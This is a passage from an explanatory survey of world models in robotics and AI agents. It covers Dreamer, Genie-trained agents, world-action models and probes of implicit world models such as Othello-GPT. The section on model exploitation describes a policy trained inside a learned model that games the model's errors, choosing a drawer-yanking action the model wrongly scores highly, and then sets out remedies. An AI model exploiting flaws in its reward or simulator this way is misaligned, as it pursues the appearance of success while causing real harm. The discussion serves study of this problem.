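Success rates from different papers are not comparable, even for the same model and task. For LeWorldModel on PushT with goals 50 steps away, Caselli and colleagues measured 52.7%, You and colleagues 43.3%, and Fu and colleagues 12.0%. The three groups chose different starting points and planner settings.

The step counts also make the goals sound farther away than they are. The PushT recordings have 10 steps a second and the cube recordings have 20, so a goal 25 steps away is 1.25 to 2.5 seconds ahead. Good planners now succeed at most simulated tasks at that range, as Liu and colleagues also found. A goal 100 steps away is 5 to 10 seconds ahead, and success rates at that range run from 100% for positioning a simulated two-jointed arm, using You and colleagues' distance, to 3.3% for LeWAM on the button puzzle.

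A real robot arm that plans from a single picture can pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere about 70% of the time, and it can open or close a drawer about as often. To fetch the spoon, the robot would have to move the cup, open the drawer, find the spoon and lift it out. If each of these four steps independently succeeded 70% of the time, the whole task would succeed 24% of the time. The robot would also need a goal picture that shows the spoon, but the spoon is hidden in the closed drawer when the robot starts.

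## Learning to act inside the model, and predicting actions together with outcomes

A robot that plans by search has to search again before every move, which takes RoboJEPA several seconds each time. The alternative, called *learning in imagination*, is to train a policy in advance inside the world model, where it tries actions and learns from predicted rewards. As Zhu explains, training builds the results of the optimization into the policy's parameters, so the agent can act without solving a planning problem each time. The policy is less flexible, however, because it is good only at tasks similar to those it was trained on, whereas a search planner accepts a new goal picture at any time.

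### Dreamer

The best-known design is Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and others began in 2019. Besides the world model, Dreamer has an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state.

The latent state has two parts. *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts Dreamer's model to find situations where a trained agent fails, describes them roughly as follows:

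- memory: mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- random part, with an observation: zₜ ~ q(z | mₜ, oₜ)
- random part, without one: zₜ ~ p(z | mₜ)

Suppose the arm has just knocked the cup. The memory m contains the knock but not its result. During training, the network q receives the next camera image, so z can record which way the cup fell. The network p predicts z from the memory alone, and training moves its predictions closer to those of q. In imagination there are no camera images, so p supplies z by drawing one possible result at random. Further outputs predict the reward and whether the episode is over.

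The actor now chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and the two continue for a limited number of steps. Since a rollout may stop before any reward arrives, the critic estimates the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the value of an imagined state:

Vₜ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1 − λ) v(zₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁]

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The number λ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the critic's estimate of the next state. At the end of the rollout, V is the critic's estimate.

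Suppose the arm moves the cup and then opens the drawer, with no reward yet. The critic assigns a value of 0.8 to the final state, because the spoon is within reach, and 0.4 to the state in between. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the estimated return is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from the state in between and 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.72) ≈ 0.50 from the starting state. If the critic's value for the starting state was 0.3, training raises it toward 0.50 and makes the actor more likely to move the cup first.

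The agent then acts in the real environment, the new experience improves the world model, and the cycle repeats. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the third Dreamer, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a hand-designed curriculum. It needed up to 100 million steps in the real game, about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

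Dreamer's world model learns mostly by reconstructing what the agent observes. DeepMind's MuZero, also from 2019, skips reconstruction and trains its latent state to predict only what its tree search needs: the reward, the value and the likely next move. MuZero mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games without being given the rules. In the kitchen, such a model could omit the tiles and include the cup only because spills reduce the reward. If somebody later asked the robot to clean the tiles, its latent state might contain nothing about them.

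### Dreamer 4

A half-trained robot practising for 58 days in a real kitchen would do a lot of damage. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore tested whether an agent could learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without any practice in the real game. The data were 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including mouse and keyboard actions and game events. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond.

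The researchers trained the agent, Dreamer 4, in three phases. First, a 2-billion-parameter world model learned to predict video frames from earlier frames and actions, using a fast form of diffusion. Next, they added a policy, which learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, and a reward predictor, which learned from the game events when a task was complete. Finally, they froze the main network and trained the policy inside the world model, starting each rollout from a recorded moment. Actions that led to more reward than the critic predicted became more likely, and the others less likely.

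The policy receives the current task, but the task can affect the predicted frames only through the actions. Otherwise, the model could learn to predict that a player whose task is to collect wood will soon have wood, whatever the player does.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had obtained diamonds. A policy built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. The most informative comparison, with Dreamer 4 before its practice in imagination, shows that practice raised success and shortened the time to reach each item, with larger gains for the harder items.

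The agent followed a fixed series of prompts that specified each task, so it did not work out the route to a diamond itself. It could hardly have learned the route from the final reward. With the paper's discount of γ = 0.997 per step, a reward one minute away keeps less than 3% of its value, and one 20 minutes away keeps almost none.

Dreamer 4's world model responds well to actions. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, which tended to add structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4 also needs few action labels. Training it with the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video improved its accuracy 85% as much as training it with all of them by one measure of image similarity, and just as much by another.

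### Practice in Genie's worlds

Dreamer 4 can practise only in Minecraft. A general video generator such as Genie could supply many different worlds, and *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports the first example of an agent learning in them. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. It needed special training to do this, since ordinary Gemini models completed only 3.2% to 7% of the tasks in the games it trained on.

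SIMA 2 attempted tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, in cities that Genie 3 generated. A separate Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, which were kept out of training.

This is good evidence that what the agent learns in one generated world carries over to others, but weaker evidence that it carries over to the real world, because Genie 3 produced both the training and the test scenes. If Genie consistently lets the player walk through bushes, an agent that learns to do so will score well in both sets of scenes. Most of the tasks were also about navigation, which requires less accurate physics than handling objects. Google presents Genie 4 as a possible place to train robots, but the launch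 demonstration that 喻 (2026) describes in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* did not involve a robot that had learned inside Genie.

### When a policy exploits the model's errors

Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent, which learned to extinguish fireballs inside its model, is an early case of what *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls model exploitation. Suppose the robot arm earns 1 point for opening the drawer but loses 0.1 points per second and 1 point for a spill. A careful pull takes four seconds and spills the cup 5% of the time, so it earns 0.55 points on average. A yank takes half a second. The model was trained on almost no yanks and predicts that they also cause spills 5% of the time, for an average of 0.90 points. The policy therefore learns to yank, even though real yanks cause spills 90% of the time and earn an average of 0.05 points.

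More thorough optimization can make the problem worse. If each of 100 ways to pull the drawer works 60% of the time, and a model's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction, the option with the highest estimate will appear to work about 85% of the time. It will still work only 60% of the time. A search planner has the same weakness, but it can correct course after each move by observing the real cup again. A policy trained entirely inside the model gets no such correction until training ends.

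One remedy is to keep the policy close to behaviour that the model has seen. Dreamer 4 penalizes departures from a frozen copy of the policy that imitates the players. In a simple version of this idea, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β)

where π₀ is the imitating policy, R is the predicted reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If people yank the drawer once in a thousand times and β is 0.3, the false advantage of yanking raises its probability only from 0.1% to about 0.3%. The penalty would hold back a yank just as firmly if it really were better, so it also limits how far practice can improve on the demonstrations.

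The choice of training data can make a model's predictions too optimistic. In half of the recordings that Dreamer 4 used in its second training phase, a player completed a task. Hafner and colleagues did not train the frame predictions on this half, because a model that sees only successful attempts will predict that every attempt succeeds.

Developers can also update the model as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. It describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains a robot policy inside a video model, then uses the improved policy's attempts to update that model. Once the robot's yanking had caused a few real spills, the model would learn to predict them. This is probably the most reliable remedy, but it requires some of the real practice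 that training inside a model is meant to avoid.

### One distribution for actions and outcomes

Dreamer 4 uses one network to predict both frames and actions. *World-action models* make this combination their central idea. Suppose 100 people face the drawer with the cup in front of it:

| | Table stays dry | Table gets wet |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cup first | 78 | 2 |
| Pull the drawer at once | 5 | 15 |

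The table answers several questions. A *policy* gives the probability of an action, so it moves the cup first 80% of the time. *Forward dynamics* gives the result of an action, and pulling at once wets the table in 15 of 20 cases, or 75%. *Inverse dynamics* gives the action behind a result. If the table stayed dry, the person had moved the cup first in 78 of 83 cases, or 94%. Zhu writes the general relation as

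p(o′, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) p(o′ | h, a, g) = p(o′ | h, g) p(a | h, o′, g)

where o′ is the next observation, a the action, h the history and g the task. The first version chooses an action and predicts its result. The second predicts a result and then finds an action that leads to it.

These probabilities describe what happened when people chose for themselves. Suppose most of those who pulled at once had lifted the cup and found it nearly empty. If the model's history leaves this out, its figure of 75% will be too low for a robot that pulls without checking. Learning the joint distribution is therefore enough to predict the effects of an agent's own choices only if the history contains whatever influenced the people's choices.

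A practical reason to train on both actions and outcomes is that predicting images gives the network much more to learn from. Zhu notes that an arm's action may consist of seven numbers, while an image contains hundreds of thousands. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes models that first generate a future and then derive actions from it, models that generate both together, and models that predict the future only during training.

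*Cosmos Policy* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford, turns a 2-billion-parameter video generator into a world-action model without changing its architecture. The researchers insert frames into the generator's sequence of compressed frames and fill them with copies of numbers such as the robot's joint angles, its next actions or the expected reward. The model trains on half of each batch to act, on a quarter to predict the result of given actions, and on a quarter to estimate the value of a result.

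Without planning, the model succeeded at 67.1% of simulated kitchen tasks after 50 human demonstrations per task. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, including folding shirts and putting candy in a zip bag, it scored 93.6 out of 100 for how much of each task it completed, higher than any policy it was compared with.

The researchers then used the model's predictions to choose between actions. These predictions were too optimistic at first because the model had trained only on successful demonstrations with this robot. It could fail to predict, for example, that the gripper would lose hold of the bag's slider. After further training on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, it predicted such slips better. Choosing the proposed action with the best predicted result raised the average score by 12.5 points on difficult versions of the two hardest tasks. A variant that estimated the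 value of each action without predicting its result did worse. Planning took about five seconds for every two seconds of movement.

### Does predicting the future improve acting?

The gain of 12.5 points came from using predictions while acting. Many newer systems skip this step to save time, so any benefit from prediction must come from training. Researchers can measure that benefit by training the same policy with and without future prediction. For Cosmos Policy, removing the future and value predictions from training lowered performance by 1.5 percentage points.

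Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *LA-JEPA*, and *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) made similar comparisons with policies that predict latent states instead of images. Both used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and LIBERO-Plus, which alters the tasks to test robustness. The success rates were:

| Test | Clémente and colleagues, with prediction | Without | *V-JEPA Policy*, with prediction | Without |
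|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.3% | 91.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 79.5% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 68.8% |

Two other systems show the same pattern. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), removing the world model lowered performance by 1.35 points on one test and 7.21 on a harder one. *SmolWAM* (2026) reports 95.5% success with its extra predictions and 89.3% without them, although those predictions included values as well as future images. The benefit is therefore fairly consistent in simulation, and often larger on harder or unfamiliar tasks. Other choices can matter more. When Clémente and colleagues replaced their V-JEPA 2.1 features with the compressed frames of a video generator, success on LIBERO-Plus fell by 10.7 points, more than twice the drop from removing prediction.

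Learning to predict can improve a policy's actions even if the policy does not use a prediction when it acts. In LA-JEPA, the actions cannot depend on the predicted future, even during training. Learning to predict only improves the features that the policy extracts from the present image. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) erased information about the future from the layers that feed the action network in models of this general kind, and found that the actions depended only weakly on that information. There is little evidence that such a policy chooses an action because of its predicted effect, as Cosmos Policy does when it plans.

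### Predicting what a click will do

Agents that use computers have good reason to predict before acting because some clicks are hard to undo. An agent booking a train ticket can list a few possible clicks, ask a language model to describe the page each would produce, and avoid the one that buys a ticket for the wrong date. Zhu lists several web agents, including WebDreamer, that use a separate simulator in this way. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) instead trains a single model, Agima, to propose actions and generate images of what the agent would see afterwards. Agima then learns when another prediction is worth making through reinforcement learning, with task success as the only reward.

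Such predictions can also hurt an agent's performance. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent either noisy or perfect predictions in text-based games. The agent chose the right action more often with perfect predictions, but did worse with noisy ones than with none. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents ignored or misused a world model's simulations.

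Their system, WorldEvolver, tries to make predictions more reliable without retraining any network. The agent drafts an action, and a language model predicts the result using the most similar actions in the system's records. If the language model assigned a low average probability to the words of its prediction, WorldEvolver hides the prediction from the agent. The agent then chooses its final action. Afterwards, the system stores what happened and, if the prediction was wrong, writes a general rule to avoid repeating the mistake. Later observations raise or lower the rule's score, and the system drops the rule if its score is no longer positive. This comes close to what Chu and colleagues call an evolver, although the corrections stay in a text memory.

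The table shows success rates for one type of agent, ReAct, on household tasks (ALFWorld) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). A task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. RAWM looks up similar cases in a fixed library, and ITP simulates further ahead.

| Language model and game | No world model | RAWM | ITP | WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 23.9% | 22.4% | 25.4% | 26.1% |
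| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 44.4% | 43.3% | 34.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 49.3% | 41.8% | 38.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 65.6% | 57.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

The older world models usually made the agents worse. WorldEvolver helped Gemma in both games, but the improvement in ALFWorld was three tasks out of 134. Results for GPT-5.4-mini were mixed, and the confidence intervals with and without WorldEvolver overlapped in every setting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model can already infer what most actions will do, so a separate predictor helps it less.

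More accurate predictions also did not raise success by a similar amount. In ScienceWorld, WorldEvolver with Gemma predicted the next observation word for word 51.6% of the time. Clearing its memory before each new sequence reduced this to 20.7%. Yet clearing the memory before each new task lowered the agents' success by only 1.1 points, measured without the confidence filter. Part of the difference arises because the agents kept their memory across the five attempts at a task. The rest arises because a wrong prediction lowers success only if it changes the agent's action and the agent can't recover after seeing the real result.

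## What trained networks represent without being asked to

Developers deliberately built the world models described so far. But a network may also encode an environment's state and rules while learning something else, such as how to predict text or choose a robot's next movement. Such an encoding is an *implicit world model*. Nobody labels its parts, so researchers have to look for it indirectly, and they disagree about whether they have found coherent models or large collections of shortcuts.

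### Probes, interventions and behavioural tests

Suppose researchers want to know whether the network that controls the robot arm represents how full the cup is. They run it on thousands of scenes, record the list of numbers h at one layer, and fit a probe to some of the scenes:

p(full | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are adjustable numbers, and σ turns the sum into a probability. If the probe gives the right answer for the remaining scenes, h contains the information. This probe is *linear* because it only adds up weighted numbers. A nonlinear probe passes h through a small network. It can decode more complicated patterns, but it may also compute the answer itself from raw data that h merely passes along. Researchers therefore try the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, to see how much it recovers when that network has learned nothing.

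A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers replace the network's activity h with h + αv, where v is the direction that separates full cups from empty ones and α sets the size of the change, and check whether the arm handles the cup differently. If so, the information can affect the action. But the network may also reach the same decision in other ways, and a large change can produce activity that no real scene would.

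Behavioural tests compare only a network's outputs, in situations where a correct model and a shortcut would give different answers. They measure reliability directly, and under some conditions an agent's choices are enough to reconstruct a transition function. However, very different mechanisms can pass the same test.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves does not record these changes, so a network that predicts legal moves from the list needs some way to keep track of them.

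In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares, with no rules and no indication that the squares form a grid. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

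They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates that never fell below 20%, against about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, but stayed at about 25% on the untrained network, so they were not simply working out the board from the moves. (Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, describe the original result as linear decoding, but the probes that worked were nonlinear.)

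To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 that no legal game could produce. The network had never trained on a game that led to one of these impossible boards, so the second result is strong evidence that it computes moves from an internal board rather than from stored sequences.

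*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so no single weighted sum gives its colour on every turn. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy for "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% for colours. Adding a direction from one of these probes to the activity at each layer changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate edits. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the wrong variable.

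Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and found similar representations of the board in all of them. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but it does not show how the networks compute the board.

### A board computed from many small rules

A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concluded that the network probably computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area, but could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure. Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable. It apparently has shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of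 those are legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions in the right way, so it seems to use both the shortcuts and the board.

A collection of small rules can still be an exact world model. One such rule in Othello is "if I play A4, D4 is mine, and B4 and C4 are yours, then B4 and C4 become mine". The game needs one rule for each playable square and each other square in line with it, with at least one square between them. These 960 rules describe every capture in the game, so a network that contained all of them would have a perfect transition function. If a set of heuristics is unreliable, the cause is therefore gaps or errors, not how small each rule is.

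Commenters on the 2024 analysis also argued that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best solution for this kind of network. Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time, so it has to work out the board from the whole list of moves at once.

### Taxi routes and an impossible Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed how misleading good predictions can be. They trained transformers on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of Manhattan taxi rides. Each route listed the start, the destination and a compass direction for every step. Nearly all the next steps the networks predicted were legal, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

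The researchers use a simple game to explain why making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns.

They therefore devised two tests of longer continuations. *Compression* tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, when the destination is also the same. *Distinction* tests whether it identifies the continuations that are legal in one situation but not in another. They also added detours by replacing some of the network's chosen steps with random legal ones.

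| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction: share of true differences found | 20% | 100% |
| Valid rides without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 1% chance of a detour per step | 69% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 10% chance per step | 8% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-route network's directions. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could have caused this, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

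The random-route network handled detours very well despite its incoherent map. The shortest-route network probably failed in large part because it had trained only on shortest paths. It was also smaller and had far fewer examples than the random-route network. But size alone does not explain the difference, because a third network, as large as the random-route one and trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, scored only 5% on compression and 24% on distinction.

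The same pattern appeared in Othello, where the network trained on random games did well on both tests and coped with detours. A version trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. A network can learn more about an environment from random behaviour than from expert behaviour, because experts leave much of it unexplored.

### Orbits without gravity

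Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network learns the law of gravity by learning to predict orbits. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

An ordinary probe may find several descriptions of the state in the same activity without showing which one the network relies on. The researchers therefore used an *inductive bias probe*, in which they gave the network a little new data and examined how it generalized. If the network had organized its knowledge around masses, relative positions and velocities, it should generalize similarly for systems with similar values of these quantities. Across 100 small artificial tasks, it often generalized differently for systems with similar values, and similarly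 for systems with different values.

They also trained it to output the gravitational force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², then used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same program recovered the correct law from the answers of a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

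That comparison is somewhat unfair because the force formula requires the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from its path. A planet's acceleration, GM/r², depends on the sun's mass M but not on the planet's own. However, the lack of information about mass does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the transformer lacked some very general assumptions. Transformers learned the Newtonian model once the researchers built in that nearby positions are similar, that small errors should not accumulate, and that the next position depends on the recent past. The amount of the past available to the network controlled which model it learned. This makes sense because a network with a long stretch of orbit can fit an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. With only the last two positions, it needs something like

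xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + a(xₜ)Δt²

where x is the position, Δt the time step and a the acceleration due to gravity. Accurate prediction therefore leads to the underlying law only if no easier pattern predicts equally well.

Othello provides another example of this pattern. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them to output the board as well. The networks' boards often contained errors but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task.

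### Physics inside video models

Researchers cannot list all the states of a video as they can for a board game, so they mostly use artificial clips whose events they control. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed encoders including V-JEPA 2 with pairs of possible and impossible events, such as an object that vanishes. In the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers, the probes did little better than chance. Their accuracy then jumped to 85–95% and declined toward the output. In clips of a rolling ball, speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through.

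In these encoders, the patterns of activity for the ball's direction and for physical possibility were nearly perpendicular, so the two judgements did not share one stored variable. A conventional physics engine would store the direction once and use it for every calculation. The encoders also spread direction over so many dimensions that changing it meant editing dozens of them together. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders represent physics in a distributed, task-specific way.

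*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it found that two or three directions in the model's activations carry most of the information about whether an event is possible. But a yes-or-no judgement needs fewer dimensions than a direction of motion does. The paper's best probe was also only 70% accurate, so there was less information to remove before its accuracy fell to chance.

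Probing results depend heavily on the choice of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) used pairs of similar real videos, only one of which showed a plausible event, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe judged both videos correctly. With V-JEPA, a linear probe got 47.5% of pairs right, while a probe with its own attention layers got 95%. The second probe can combine information from different moments, so some of the physics may come from the probe itself.

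Their results also weaken the contrast, noted earlier with RoboJEPA, between V-JEPA 2.1's better depth estimates and its lower physics score. Over three training runs of the probe, the physics scores of V-JEPA 2.1 and V-JEPA 2 had standard deviations of 5.2 and 11.8 points, so the gap of about 7 points could easily be due to chance.

### The ball in the box

To fetch the spoon, the robot needs a world model that keeps representing it while the drawer is closed. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2 for this ability with simulated balls. They hid the part of the picture that a ball was crossing and had the model's predictor fill in the missing latent states. They checked whether the predicted states were closer to the encoder's representation of a scene with the ball or without it.

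For one of the three model sizes, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases just after the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The other two sizes' predictions shifted away from that scene almost as fast. The result depends partly on the test, because the first model's predictions stayed closer to the scene with the ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in its original training.

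In another test, a box closed over the ball and carried it away. For the next three and a half seconds, a linear probe could detect from the encoder's representation of the box whether the ball was inside, with at least 91% accuracy. But when the researchers applied the same probe to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. The predictor barely used the information available from the encoder. Cosmos, a model that predicts video tokens in sequence, retained a ball in a stationary box but not in a moving one.

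Brief extra training on simulated boxes raised V-JEPA 2's success with the ball in the box to 100%. In the earlier test, however, the retrained model often still predicted a hidden ball even when the end of the clip showed that it was gone. The training also raised the score on a standard physics benchmark from 84.2% to 93.3%, but so did similar training without boxes, so the benchmark does not measure how well a model handles hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2.1 or the version of V-JEPA 2 that plans robot actions.

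### Prediction, reconstruction and actions

For an agent, it also matters whether a latent state carries information about actions. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, trained probes to recover a simulated robot's actions from the features of various encoders. They also measured the effect of fine-tuning the encoders with an inverse dynamics loss. The scores are R² values, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average action and negative values are worse:

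| Encoder | What it learned to do | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict latent states of hidden video | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Reconstruct pixels of hidden video | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Represent still images | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos image tokenizer | Reconstruct the image it receives | −0.36 | −0.29 |

Yeom and colleagues summarize this as "prediction over reconstruction", but VideoMAE also reconstructs pixels, and its original score is slightly higher than V-JEPA 2's. The two best encoders both learned to infer missing parts of videos instead of copying a visible image. But they also differ from the other encoders in data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training task.

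The original scores come from only four test tasks. Across all 26 tasks, V-JEPA 2's score fell to about zero and VideoMAE's to −0.19. The benefit of inverse dynamics is better supported, because it held across all 26 tasks and largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the actions. However, using the improved features as extra training targets for a robot policy did not clearly raise the policy's overall success.

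*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) provides better evidence for latent prediction because it tests whether a planner can use the features. With the same predictor and planner attached to each frozen encoder, only the encoder trained by latent prediction still supported planning when the images were degraded, and only that encoder transferred to a new manipulation task.

### Kind or degree?

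In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) describes an image classifier that was supposed to recognize skin cancer. It had learned that pictures with rulers in them were more likely to show malignant lesions, which was true of its training data. Mitchell uses this example to ask whether large language models have just learned many more such shortcuts, or whether they have "compressed, simulatable models" that capture causes. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever takes the second view. He argues that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text accurately learns a compressed representation of the world.

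The orbit study shows that accurate prediction alone does not establish this. A better reply to the sceptics is that some networks have been shown to compute with more than surface patterns. Othello-GPT's predictions follow its internal board even when that board shows a position that legal play cannot reach. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends on those representations.

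Mitchell also describes a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that treats the difference as one of degree and ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table covers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, and a mechanical model with moving planets also shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator can be used to work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. In 2025 Mitchell saw little evidence that language models contained detailed simulators. The failures of the taxi and orbit networks do not show what current systems represent, because those networks were small and trained for one task, and models have advanced a great deal since then.

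A possible difference in kind is whether all of a network's predictions depend on one shared state. Othello-GPT comes close, because editing one disc in its internal board changes its predictions about the legality of every move that disc affects. The orbit network does not, since its force law varied from sample to sample. But the amount of sharing also varies by degree. Othello-GPT combines a board with late-game shortcuts, and video encoders use some of the same attention heads for direction and physical possibility but store the results separately.

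A list of the questions a network answers correctly, and under what conditions, is therefore more informative than the label "world model." Before relying on a model to fetch the spoon, a developer would need to check that its predictions still include the spoon after the drawer closes, and a high average score for intuitive physics does not establish that.

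## Whether agency requires a world model, and whether a world model makes an agent

A thermostat selects actions without a world model, and some researchers have argued that far more capable agents can too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), arguing that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a cup whenever it needs to does not have to store or predict the cup's position. It can nudge the cup and look again to see where it is now, whereas an internal model takes effort to build and goes out of date. Brooks built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that connected sensors to motors fairly directly.

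Brooks's argument is weakest where an agent can't look at what it needs to know, or can look only when it's too late. A robot's camera can't show a spoon inside a closed drawer, and a robot that has to yank the drawer to learn that this spills a cup will learn it only after the spill. Yet agents without an explicit world model have since done much more than wander around a laboratory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept in *General agents contain world models* that the success of such agents, including robot policies like RT-2 and π0, has largely borne out Brooks's argument.

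These agents may still have some kind of world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites navigation agents that developed what look like internal maps, although their designers gave them no mapping module. Perhaps an agent cannot become general without acquiring a world model. Richens and colleagues prove a version of this claim.

### What an agent's choices reveal

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must observe the state completely. The agent takes its history and a goal as input and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or several such sequences joined by "or", and its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to a maximum depth n,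 its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent works or how it learned.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

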